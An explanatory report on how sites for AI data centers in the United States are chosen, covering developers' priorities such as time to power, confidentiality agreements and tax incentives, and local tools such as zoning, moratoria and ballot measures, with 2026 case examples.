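# Who should decide where AI data centers are built: local communities or the market

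## What AI data centers are and who decides where they go

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers, with its own equipment for power and cooling. Companies have run them for decades to store files, stream video and handle online purchases. The current building boom comes largely from artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies need very large numbers of chips to train a model, and more to answer users' requests. Each new site needs land, a lot of electricity, often water, and in most places a permit from a local government.

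In the United States, two ways of choosing sites for AI data centers now conflict. Developers and investors look for places where they expect to earn the most, while local governments and voters permit, restrict or refuse what the developers propose. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York State, reports that supporters promise growth, jobs and a larger tax base, and that critics dispute those gains and point to energy and water use, noise, strain on the grid and higher household electricity bills.

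By October 2026, local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 moratoria (temporary halts on applications or approvals) and other restrictions on data centers, 534 of them in 2026, according to Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. Data centers' demand for electricity is also rising. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). It projects 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843. The projection is based on expected purchases of computing equipment and assumes no big change in regulation or in the supply of grid power, so it also assumes that there will be sites for the equipment. Worldwide, data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, the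 International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates. Its newer projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies.

### Inside a data center

Most of the equipment on the site either powers the chips or cools them. Servers sit in racks, alongside storage drives and network switches. Power distribution units control the flow of electricity to the racks and the cooling equipment, and diesel generators outside provide backup if the grid fails. One data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 245 generators, according to Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy. Some campuses also generate their own electricity with gas turbines. Roughly half the power runs the computing equipment and about 40% runs the cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity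 Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a paper for the US Congress. The rest goes to lighting, security systems and distribution losses.

The owner of a colocation data center leases space to other companies. IEEE's *Data Centers* describes the operator as managing the shared building while each tenant controls its own servers. A hyperscale data center is a very large one that a cloud or AI company builds mainly for its own computing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale infrastructure, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council.

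For a town, the difference shows in who stands behind the forecast of demand. A company building for itself is betting on its own need for computing. A colocation owner is betting that tenants will come and stay. (The line blurs when one cloud company leases a whole colocation building.)

Industry analysts define a "very large" data center as one with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of space. Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) also includes a power threshold of more than 100 megawatts. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan says the server and floor-space figures are far below the current standard. He points to a project in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, that is planned for more than 2 million square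 feet and 1,400 megawatts. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will cover about 3,650 acres, which Wiseman compares to the size of a large city's airport, including its runways.

### What a megawatt means

The megawatt (MW) is a unit of electric power, and a data center's size in megawatts usually means the most power it can draw at once. One megawatt drawn for all 8,760 hours of a year comes to 8.76 million kilowatt-hours. The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*, so one megawatt equals the usage of about 830 homes. The Congressional Research Service rounds this to 800.

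| Maximum draw | Homes, at full power all year | Homes, at half power on average | What it is typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 16,000 | 8,000 | A traditional data center |
| 100 MW | 80,000 | 40,000 | The lower edge of hyperscale |
| 1,000 MW | 800,000 | 400,000 | A very large new AI campus |

The half-power column accounts for the fact that data centers rarely use all the power they have requested. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of the grid connection because of spare capacity and maintenance, though they say the evidence is thin. Published comparisons with household use also vary. IEA's *Artificial intelligence* equates 100 MW with 100,000 households, while Wiseman's rule of thumb of 400 to 600 homes per megawatt gives 40,000 to 60,000. A claim that a project will use as much power as a given number of homes can easily be off by a factor of two.

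Yearly averages also don't show peak demand, which utilities worry about most. Lawson and colleagues explain that the US grid has room for new demand in most hours of the year, and that planners design it for the few hours when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. A data center that can use less power in those hours is easier to supply than one of the same size that can't.

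### Who controls what

Several parties share the decision about where a data center goes. The landowner can sell the parcel, lease it or grant an option (a paid right to buy it later). The developer finds the site, assembles the land, raises money from investors and applies for permits. Its main bargaining power is that it can build elsewhere. The AI or cloud company decides whether it wants computing capacity in that region. It sometimes develops the site itself and sometimes leases from a developer. When it leases, investors have little reason to fund the building until such a company has signed or seems likely to.

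Much of this happens before the public hears of the project. Miklian writes that options on land and confidential talks over infrastructure and tax incentives come before any hearing, and Green says policymakers have signed nondisclosure agreements.

The utility controls the connection to the grid. American states long ago gave electric utilities local monopolies in return for a duty to serve everyone in their territory at rates approved by a regulator. If a project is too big for the local grid, the utility will therefore usually make it wait until new lines or power plants are ready. Lawson and colleagues note that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, so the wait alone can rule out a site. Developers can try to avoid the wait by generating power on site, but most still prefer to buy from the utility.

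Cities and counties control land use, so they decide whether a data center may be built on a given parcel and on what terms, within the powers their state gives them. The state can expand or withdraw those powers. Wiseman reports that West Virginia has removed local control over the location of data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". States also regulate what utilities charge and where new power lines run. Federal agencies deal with air and water pollution, endangered species and the interstate power system, and generally leave the choice of site to others.

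Residents have the least direct control. They elect the officials, speak at hearings and in some places vote on the project itself. They also want different things. The landowner who stands to gain from the sale may well be a resident. Among residents who organize against a project, Miklian writes, some want to keep it out, some want time to study it, and others would accept it on better terms. Homeowners with time to attend hearings have more influence than their neighbors.

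### Market siting and the local veto

Under market siting, developers and investors choose a location based on what they expect to earn there at the prices they face. For example, a developer might pay extra for a field beside a substation with spare capacity because an earlier connection brings earlier income. According to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026), power is usually the most important factor, followed closely by fiber-optic connections, while water, taxes and the cost of land also matter.

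The calculation leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the deal and are missing from its price. If a data center's cooling fans keep a neighbor awake, neither the buyer nor the seller of the land pays for the lost sleep. Market siting reflects such a cost only when someone puts a price on it, for example through a fee or a lawsuit.

Zoning addresses the same problem by keeping uses apart. Local zoning rules allow a use of land in some places, bar it in others, or set conditions on it. A county might, for example, allow data centers in an industrial district but not in a residential one. A local veto goes further by letting a local government or its voters stop a project in their area. On November 3, 2026, for example, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings for data centers.

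### What "a say" can mean

People who agree that a community should have a say may still disagree about what that means. In the weakest sense, it means that residents learn of a proposal in time to react. In the 15 counties where Miklian found that reporters had published the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, the median notice was only 12 days.

Residents can object at a hearing, but officials can still approve the project. The hearing's value depends on when it is held. Miklian points out that before a council grants permits, it is still deciding whether to allow the project at all. Afterwards, it has an approval to defend, and the discussion may narrow to the terms of the project.

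A stronger form of local control is to approve a project only if the developer accepts conditions, such as limits on noise or water use. The strongest is refusal, which may cover one project or every data center in the area. Green's proposal includes both, since he wants communities to have a stronger voice on whether to welcome data centers and on what conditions.

A moratorium falls between setting conditions and refusing, since it stops projects temporarily without deciding whether they can be built. After a public hearing on March 3, 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously paused new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more for 180 days, but let two projects already in permitting go ahead under the existing rules. This gave residents time to shape future projects but did nothing for those who wanted the two existing ones stopped. Boise, Idaho, had no applications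 for "mega data centers" when its council approved a moratorium on them on November 10, 2026, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

### Two arguments, and the questions they answer

One argument holds that residents are entitled to refuse a project that investors want. The people who live beside a data center put up with its noise and its use of local land and water, while most of its owners and users live elsewhere. On this view, a community that is entitled to refuse a quarry is also entitled to refuse a data center, however profitable it would be.

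The other argument is that local officials should not substitute their own judgment of demand for the market's. Investors lose their own money if customers don't want the computing, while a county board usually knows less about demand and has no money at risk. On this view, officials should not vote against a data center because they think AI is a bubble or the country already has enough data centers, since those are business forecasts that should be left to investors.

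Both can be right, because whether a project will make money is a separate question from whether its neighbors should bear its effects. A council can accept that a data center would fill with customers within a year and still refuse it because the generators would stand next to a school. It can also think the whole AI boom is foolish but have no grounds to object, if the site is remote and only the investors would lose money.

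A wrong forecast of demand can cost people who never invested in a data center. A utility may build lines and power plants for a data center that never opens, or opens at half the planned size, and its other customers may have to keep paying for them. The industry calls such spending stranded cost. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs analysis from May 2026 that expected only about 50–60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to come online on time, amid delays and cancellations. An official who asks whether the demand is real may therefore be asking who will pay if it is not.

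## How developers and investors choose a site

Developers begin a data center project by judging who will pay for the computing. Those that plan to lease the building often start without a signed tenant. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed 1.4-million-square-foot data center told officials that several companies were interested and that one would join if the project won approval (Huangpu, *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, 2026). In Lovejoy, Georgia, a land developer that had worked mostly on residential projects proposed a data center on about 400 acres, but it was unclear whether the company had a tenant or a partner (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *OpenAI's 20B data center dominated Georgia headlines but it wasn't alone*, 2026).

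Forecasting costs less than the later steps, and companies do it in private. If a developer has no tenant yet when a town reviews the project, the town can't ask the eventual user how much water and power it expects to need.

### Screening regions

Operators next look for places where the project is technically possible. They check for high-capacity power, long-distance fiber, land where the rules could allow heavy industrial use and, if the cooling needs it, a large water supply. Bahar and Wright (2026) write in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* that only places that pass these checks compete on costs, tax incentives and local terms. A campus that needs 100 to 500 megawatts has to be near high-voltage transmission lines, typically 345 kilovolts or more. A county that already has the substations can join the shortlist at little extra cost, while one without them may first need years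 of utility planning.

Data centers cluster. The national atlas that Bahar and Wright use lists 1,242 of them in only 209 counties, and Virginia alone has 292. Of the two main types of data center company, hyperscale companies look for cheap land and power, while colocation companies want to be close to existing networks in big cities. The median county that hosts only hyperscale facilities has 36,000 private-sector jobs, compared with 366,000 for colocation. Of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, 47 now have at least two, so a county board that approves one may in practice be deciding on several.

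Ma studied whether data centers attract power plants. In US counties from 2010 to 2024, a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area was associated with roughly 2 to 3 MW more new generating capacity. The relationship was strongest in the West and reversed in the Northeast. Ma concludes that existing power is not the main reason data centers locate where they do, which conflicts with what developers report. The inference looks weak because developers may pick places where they expect new capacity, as Ma acknowledges, and because a county's own power plants are a poor guide to what its transmission lines can deliver.

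The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, the vast majority in counties with more than 50,000 people. About half would be on unincorporated land, outside city limits.

### Land, power and tax talks

In a promising region, the developer takes options to buy parcels of land. An option ties up much less money than a purchase, so the developer can hold several sites and drop the ones that fail. Buyers often act through shell companies, which keep the real owner's name off public records. Amazon has used one called Vadata and Google has used one called Sharka, according to Bahar and Wright.

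While a developer is choosing a site, neighbors may see only the surveyors. In Bells, Texas, realtor Mason McCallister noticed survey markers near land his family has owned for about 150 years. He searched property records, knocked on doors and mapped the companies signing contracts around him. He got confirmation months later, when he drove 100 miles to a town hall about another project and questioned the developer's chief executive, The Texas Tribune reports.

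The developer also asks the utility to study whether and when the grid can supply the site. For sites above 75 MW, the Texas Legislature has set a minimum fee of $100,000 for the first study, which is small for a project of this size. The request stays private because ERCOT, the state's grid operator, publishes only totals. A secured power supply makes the site much more valuable. In *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026), a Chicago developer says that some developers who fear losing a zoning fight consider selling once they have secured power. The company that secures the power may therefore not plan to build or run the data center.

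Local governments can also approve or endorse tax breaks before the public knows which company would receive them. Fort Worth approved its incentive agreement for a Meta data center before the public knew that the company was Meta. In 2025, commissioners in Hood County, Texas, approved a letter supporting a property tax waiver for a company whose name was not public. An economic development official told them that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from answering their questions. The commissioners withdrew the letter in January 2026 after a public outcry.

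Developers usually file the public application last. In Michigan, proposals can become public months after developers have quietly secured land and electricity, according to The Manchester Mirror (2025). Crusoe, which is building a very large data center in Abilene, Texas, told state grid officials that local outreach typically begins after it has land and has started choosing contractors and arranging finance. A developer can have spent heavily by this stage. A company backed by the investment firm Brookfield spent tens of millions of dollars planning an 800-acre Virginia campus before dropping it in May 2026, the Butler Eagle reports. The name of the company that will use the data center can stay secret even longer. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, an unnamed customer had already committed more than $200 million to a 1,800 MW campus, according to Kearl, an energy analyst.

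### Why time to power usually comes first

Time to power is how long a developer must wait before a site can draw the electricity it needs. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) puts the usual wait for a very large grid connection at two to six years in favorable regions and five to eight years in areas that need new power plants and lines. Generating power on site is not always faster, because the wait for large gas turbines is four to seven years.

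*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) adds to the cost of energy at each US location the rent that the chips could have earned while the site was being built or waiting for a connection. On energy cost alone, the grid was generally cheaper than on-site power. With the lost rent included, an off-grid system of solar panels and batteries, which the paper assumes takes two years to build, became the cheapest option in 85% of locations. That share fell to 55% if developers could get a gas plant running in three years instead of four. The grid was still cheapest in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years.

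The model assumes that developers can buy land easily. A solar campus needs hundreds or thousands of acres, so a zoning fight could easily use up the time the campus was supposed to save. The estimates of grid waits are also based on data from power plants waiting to connect, because good data on large customers is lacking.

### An illustrative example: six months against one cent

Suppose a company can choose between two 100 MW sites. The second would open six months earlier, but its electricity would cost one cent more per kilowatt-hour.

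Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 131 MW at its peak, so a 100 MW site would hold about 76,000. They value an hour's use of one chip at $2.40, the market rent. Six months is 4,380 hours, so choosing the slower site means giving up:

76,000 chips × 4,380 hours × $2.40 = about $800 million in rent

If the faster site drew its full 100 MW all year, it would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. The extra cent would then cost about $8.8 million a year, or $175 million over 20 years.

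The $800 million overstates the loss because it is revenue, not profit, and the company could use the chips elsewhere or buy them later. But even if profit were only a fifth of the rent, the delay would cost $160 million, enough to pay the extra cent for 18 years. Land prices matter even less. An extra $50,000 per acre on a 200-acre site comes to $10 million, less than three days' rent from the chips.

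This holds only if the price difference is small and customers are waiting. An extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $88 million a year and exceed the $160 million within two years. Opening early is also worth much less if the building would have stood half empty.

A 180-day moratorium like the one in Birmingham, Alabama, is expensive for a developer whose power is ready, because it delays the project by about that long. A developer whose grid connection is four years away may be able to wait it out at little cost.

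### Confidentiality agreements

Much of the secrecy comes from nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), in which officials promise not to share what a company tells them. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 Virginia data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

The same report gives a timeline for a $3.6 billion project in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. State officials signed NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024, 16 months before the local development board voted on the deal. Board members signed theirs in January 2026 and voted for the deal at an open meeting on April 23, after discussing it only briefly. The public announcement followed in May, and residents questioned the company at a town hall in June.

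Companies and officials give several reasons for NDAs. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Huangpu that news of a company's interest can affect land prices and reveal its plans to competitors. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, cited securities law, saying that a new campus can move a listed company's share price, so officials who know about it need to understand that they can't trade on the information or tip off others. He also conceded that NDAs feel "sneaky to people." Louisiana's economic development secretary argued that companies share more with officials who have signed. Early talks may also end without a deal. A Texas water authority signed an NDA with a developer in February 2026 and turned down the developer's request in May because the authority didn't have enough water.

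Most of these reasons are temporary. Once the developer has options on the land, sellers can't raise the price, and once a listed company has announced the campus, insider trading is no longer a concern. Neither reason justifies withholding a project's water and power needs from the people at a zoning hearing. Diorio himself suggested limiting how long NDAs last or which topics they cover. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without signing any NDAs, and posted the land, water, power and tax agreements on its website.

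NDAs also weaken local governments as negotiators. A company that talks to five counties knows what all five have offered, while each county knows only its own offer. Meta required everyone involved in the talks over its Hyperion campus to sign the company's own NDA, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026).

Secrecy mainly leaves residents less time to respond. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials knew of a proposed campus a year before residents did. Documents showing its full extent came out only days before a rezoning vote, Levy reports. Secrecy also becomes more useful to developers as opposition spreads, because people who learn early that a project is a data center can organize against it sooner.

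Microsoft said in spring 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and in August Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from using them on data center projects. Pennsylvania's House has voted 171 to 31 to limit a tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs, but the state Senate had not acted by August.

### Several sites at once

Developers commonly file power requests at several locations and then choose among them by the timing and cost of the connection, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 reforms interconnection and co-location rules for data centers*. Each request looks like new demand to grid planners. In May 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 438,000 MW of large customers seeking a connection in Texas, 89% of them data centers. The United States has a little over 1,200,000 MW of generating capacity. By late July, about 205,000 MW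 had the studies needed to enter ERCOT's first joint planning round, and another 315 projects lacked them.

Texas law now requires customers requesting more than 75 MW of power to disclose any similar request in the state whose approval would lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. But the disclosure goes to the utility, so residents may not learn that their town is a backup site.

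Developers can spread land-use applications in the same way. In Upper Merion Township, Pennsylvania, developer Brian O'Neill backed eight data center proposals totaling more than 4 million square feet, which were filed about 10 days before the township adopted new rules for data centers. In neighboring Plymouth Township, O'Neill had withdrawn a similar plan under public pressure in November 2025 and submitted it again months later, MONTCO.Today (2026) reports. Neighbors can't easily tell whether a developer plans to build all eight data centers or expects only one or two to go ahead. They may have to fight every proposal, and fight again if a withdrawn plan is resubmitted.

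Holding several sites also strengthens a developer's threat to build elsewhere. The threat works on officials who want the tax revenue, but Miklian points out that it is much less effective with residents, who get few jobs from a data center and may be happy to see it leave.

### Tax incentives

Bahar and Wright report that at least 35 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, and that packages routinely exceed $100 million per facility. Texas expects its sales tax exemption to cost more than $3.2 billion over two years. Virginia's cost about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Brookings' summary of Bahar and Wright's research.

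The size of incentives relative to construction spending depends heavily on the type of data center. Bahar and Wright find that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale facilities and 62% in counties with colocation facilities.

On a hyperscale campus that costs $1 billion to build, 2% is $20 million. The chips in the example above would bring in that much rent in under five days. Tax cuts are therefore unlikely to attract a hyperscale company to a county without power, and they are probably unnecessary in a county that has it. A tax break could still decide between two counties with equally good power, land and fiber. They would then be bidding against each other for a project that one of them would have got anyway, and most of the gain would go to the company.

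For colocation, 62% is large enough to change a decision. Competition between localities may therefore have the most influence over colocation centers, which Bahar and Wright estimate do less for local employment. But the percentages don't show what developers would have done without the money, so some colocation developers may also have been paid for a choice they had already made.

Officials have other motives for offering incentives. Miklian cites research suggesting that voters give officials credit for attracting companies. Some county leaders in Texas told The Texas Tribune that they feel pressure to sign tax agreements because they see no other way to make companies disclose details of their projects.

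### Where the process departs from a free market

Most developers have to buy power from a monopoly utility at rates that a regulator approves, so they usually can't pay more to get it sooner, as they could in an ordinary market. Instead, the shortage mainly results in a queue. A company that holds a site with an early connection can sell it at a premium, because buyers will pay extra for early power even though the utility doesn't charge extra for it. Much of that premium goes to the company that requested its connection first.

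The other departures lower the developer's costs at other people's expense. Tax exemptions do this openly, while shared grid costs are harder to see. Newkirk and colleagues note that utilities recover the cost of upgrades through rates, and *AI for AI* (2026) adds that higher wholesale power prices fall on households and businesses that did not cause the new demand.

| Item | What reaches the developer as a price | What can fall on others |
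|---|---|---|
| Land | The option and the purchase price | Loss of farmland, open space or a neighbor's view |
| Time | Income lost while waiting | Delays for other customers in the same queue |
| Electricity | The approved rate for the power it uses | Higher wholesale prices for everyone else |
| Grid upgrades | The share that the utility bills to it | The share that other customers pay through rates |
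| Water | The water utility's rate | Shortages, and upgrades that raise other people's rates |
| Taxes | Whatever the exemptions leave | Lost public revenue |
| Noise and generator exhaust | Equipment or payments that a permit, law or court requires | The rest of the nuisance |

Local opposition now makes some of the items in the right-hand column a cost for developers. Nixon Peabody's *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026), a law firm's advice to the industry, says that regulation and community action now affect site selection as much as access to power does. Microsoft has listed community opposition and local moratoria as risks in a securities filing. But how much opposition costs a developer depends on how well the neighbors organize, which may have little to do with how much harm the data center would cause. A developer who avoids opposition may end up in a place where people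 have less time to attend hearings or heard about the project too late.

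## How local governments permit, restrict or block a data center

A developer that has land and a likely power supply still needs local permission to build. Permission is much easier to get if the zoning code already allows a data center on the parcel, because officials then only check the plans against written standards. Otherwise the developer has to persuade elected officials to change the code, and they can usually refuse.

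American courts give local governments more freedom to make rules than to apply them. A council that writes or changes a rule is making a legislative decision. It can weigh almost anything that affects the public welfare, and judges rarely overrule it on the merits. Officials who apply an existing rule to one application are making an administrative decision, so they have to follow the standards in the code and have evidence for their findings. In some states, residents can force a public vote on a legislative decision but not on an administrative one.

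The details vary between states and even between neighboring towns, but this is the usual pattern:

| Instrument | Who starts it | Who decides | What they may consider | Usual challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-right approval | The developer | Planning staff or a planning commission | Whether the plans meet the written standards | Appeal to a zoning board, then a court |
| Conditional use permit | The developer | A board or council, after a hearing | Whether this project meets the code's criteria | Appeal arguing that the evidence doesn't support the decision |
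| Rezoning or special district | The developer, the landowner or the government | The elected council or county board | Almost anything that affects the public welfare | Lawsuit, often over notice and hearings; in some states, a referendum |
| Setback and noise limits | The government | The elected council or county board | The same | Lawsuit, or a request for an exception |
| Moratorium | The government | The elected council or county board | Whether it needs time to study the issue and write rules | Lawsuit over legal authority, length or pending applications |
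| Voter initiative | Residents, by petition | Voters | Anything they like | Lawsuit over the petition or over the new law |
| Referendum | Residents, by petition | Voters | Whether to keep a measure that officials passed | Lawsuit over whether voters may decide the matter |

### Projects that the code already allows

If a data center is a by-right use, the zoning code already allows it, and officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards. Trenton, Ohio, a city of about 15,000, took this approach in 2025 when it changed its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The real estate developer Prologis then got the required approval for its site plan for a building of nearly a million square feet, and a neighbor's appeal failed in June 2026.

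At that stage, a neighbor gains more by arguing that the plan breaks a specific rule than by arguing that the city shouldn't have data centers, because the council has already decided to allow them. Residents who want to influence a by-right project therefore need to take part when the council writes the rules, when they may not yet know that a project is coming. Trenton agreed to sell the land to Prologis in spring 2024, but most residents learned of the deal only when the sale closed in fall 2025, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026).

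A conditional use permit gives officials more discretion. The code allows data centers in a district in principle, but a board decides case by case whether a project meets criteria such as protecting neighbors from noise. If a developer wanted to put 40 diesel generators 300 feet from a row of houses, the board could require quieter generators or limit the hours when the company tests them. It could also refuse the permit if the evidence showed that no condition would solve the problem. Its members' belief that AI is a bubble normally wouldn't be a valid reason to refuse, since it has nothing to do with the criteria.

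Setbacks (minimum distances from a property line or a home) and noise limits apply to every project, so officials don't have to negotiate them case by case. In Trenton's new district, the building must stand farther from the property line, behind an eight-foot bank of earth planted with trees.

Strict setbacks can amount to a ban on small data centers while having much less effect on the largest ones. A square 20-acre parcel is about 930 feet on a side, so a 500-foot setback from every property line would leave nowhere to build. On a square 800-acre campus, the same rule would leave about 550 acres to build on.

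### Changing the zoning

When the code doesn't allow a data center, the developer usually asks for a rezoning, which moves the parcel into a district that allows one. Some governments create a special district with its own rules, as Trenton did. Others have the council decide on each site. Chandler, Arizona, amended its code in 2022 after residents had complained for years about the hum of existing data centers. A new data center there needs the council's specific approval as part of a planned development, and the developer has to study the noise it will make. In December 2025 the council unanimously turned down a proposed AI data center.

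A council's reasons for a rezoning are hard to challenge in court, so opponents often challenge the procedure. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents sued in May 2026 over three zoning measures for an Amazon data center. Ohio rules require a public hearing on most zoning measures, 30 days' notice in a local publication and letters to adjoining landowners at least 20 days ahead, according to WYSO's *Federal judge* (2026). In July a federal judge barred the city from deciding on Amazon's site plan until it redid the rezoning, the rules on generator noise and the ordinance that made data centers a permitted use. WCPO reports that residents will also be able to call experts and cross-examine witnesses at future hearings.

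After a procedural win like this, a council can still pass the same measures again with proper notice, but opponents gain time and a second hearing that they know about. Residents of Yorkville, Illinois, have also sued over notice for a 1,034-acre campus. In a separate suit, they asked a court to void the rezoning for another project and halt its construction, according to Shaw Local (2026).

Opponents can also use environmental law to delay a project. In May 2026, a Minnesota judge halted a $1 billion data center planned for Google after an environmental group questioned whether the project's environmental review was adequate. The developer estimated that the delay could cost about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. That is small compared with the project's cost, so delay alone may not make a developer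 give up.

Developers sue too, and a small government may struggle to resist. Saline Township, Michigan, settled a lawsuit by the developers of the $7 billion OpenAI campus there, allowing the project to go ahead. A resident alleged that the township had never voted in public to settle, but a judge refused to let her join the case, Planet Detroit reports. By then the developers had paid the electric utility a nonrefundable $40 million deposit, and $2 billion in specialized equipment was on order, according to their lawyer.

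Some councils have banned data centers throughout their territory. More than 25 New Jersey municipalities had done so by August 2026, and two of them had been sued (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). Andover Township officials first moved to rezone an industrial site for a data center, then reversed course after residents protested. In Monroe Township, a developer sued for $300 million after officials banned data centers and denied its application to build a million-square-foot one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

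The Monroe suit quotes the mayor as promising, weeks before the ban passed, to "deny any applications for that use," according to The Jersey Vindicator. Such remarks can hurt a town in court because they suggest officials decided before considering the application. In some states, a developer can also argue that a ban is exclusionary zoning, meaning it unlawfully keeps a legitimate land use out of a whole municipality.

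### Moratoria

A moratorium gives a government time to write new rules before more applications arrive under the old ones. Councils can impose one quickly. Greenwood reports that Boise's moratorium took effect four days after the mayor proposed it, and that no developer there had a pending application to defend.

Councils disagree about how much time they need. In Memphis, Tennessee, an 18-month pause failed in a 6–6 tie, and in October the council passed a 135-day pause 7–5. A few months may be too short. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August 2026. On November 9, its council debated the proposed rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. The same day, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027. A council that keeps extending a moratorium ends up with something close to a ban without having to defend one.

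A moratorium's wording determines which projects it stops. Birmingham's pause covers projects of 20 MW or more, so a 19 MW project could still apply. The city also let two pending projects continue, which Miklian identifies as a DC Blox expansion and the Nebius AI Factory. Independence, Missouri, likewise exempted a Nebius project already under review. Edmond's moratorium is broader, since the city won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center.

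Developers with pending applications are the most likely to sue. In Cave City, Kentucky, a company that filed its plans before the moratorium argues in its complaint that it has a right to a planning commission hearing (Kentucky Industrial Alliance, 2026). In Lordstown, Ohio, developers say the zoning administrator refused their application in October 2025 because the village council was considering a ban. The council passed the ban on November 3 and unanimously repealed it on December 1, two days before the developers expected it to take effect. By then, the developers had asked the state's supreme court to make the village process their application (WFMJ, *Lordstown answers data center developer's legal action in Ohio Supreme Court*).

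### Initiatives and referendums

Residents who can't persuade their council may be able to take the question to voters. They can propose a law by petition for voters to decide on, which is called an initiative, or ask voters to overturn something that officials have already passed, which is called a referendum. Not every state or city allows both.

In July 2026, Trenton residents filed a petition to amend the city charter and ban data centers of more than 25 MW. The limit would allow a traditional data center but not a large AI campus.

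The Trenton city council refused to put the amendment to a vote, saying the petition needed 820 signatures, or 10% of the city's 8,197 registered voters. The petition had 336 valid signatures. The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled in *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) that the 10% applied to votes cast in the last municipal election. Only 1,277 people had voted, so 128 signatures were enough. The court ordered the council to submit the amendment to voters 60 to 120 days after passing the necessary ordinance. The council chose the November 3 election, WVXU (2026) reports.

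Because turnout had been so low, less than 2% of registered voters could put a ban on the ballot. That makes it easy for residents to raise the issue, but an initiative is an inflexible way to settle it. Trenton's voters could only accept or reject a 25 MW limit. They could not approve a 40 MW project on the condition that it use quiet cooling equipment, as a council could have.

In Ohio, a village council can exempt a measure from referendum by declaring it an emergency, but it must explain why the measure cannot wait the usual 30 days to take effect. In April 2026 Ashville's council used an emergency resolution to approve preliminary terms with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas power plant. The terms exempted the project from the village's own moratorium. The state supreme court ruled that the village had not explained why waiting would cause a problem, so an official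 had to pass the residents' referendum petition on to the county elections board, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026).

The court did not decide whether the resolution was a legislative act, which voters can overturn, or an administrative one, which they can't. The resolution went on the ballot, and voters rejected it in November. A routine site plan approval would usually be administrative, so voters could not overturn it.

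Even a successful petition may not lead to a binding vote. In September, the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a proposed measure to restrict data centers in Wilmington (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). Of the 42 local data center questions that Miklian identified on November 2026 ballots, 10 were advisory, so officials don't have to follow the results.

### Vested rights in Trenton

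Trenton's amendment passed with about 80% of the vote. The Prologis data center, reportedly for Amazon Web Services, was already under construction and would draw 250 MW, ten times the new limit. Whether the amendment can stop it depends on vested rights, which protect a developer from rule changes made after it received or relied on a permit. These rights are meant to keep a company that builds what a city approved from losing its investment because the city later changes its rules.

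States differ on when this protection begins. In many, the developer must have a valid permit and have spent substantial money in good faith reliance on it. In others, the developer only has to file a complete application.

Prologis claims the stronger position because it has permits and has spent money on the project. It says that the city began approving its plans in September 2025 and issued a zoning certificate on December 16, formally determining that the site could be used for a data center. Giella reports that the city kept issuing permits in spring 2026 while the neighbor's appeal was pending. In July, the same week residents filed their petition, the city also approved a 15-year property tax abatement of 75% on each new building, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026).

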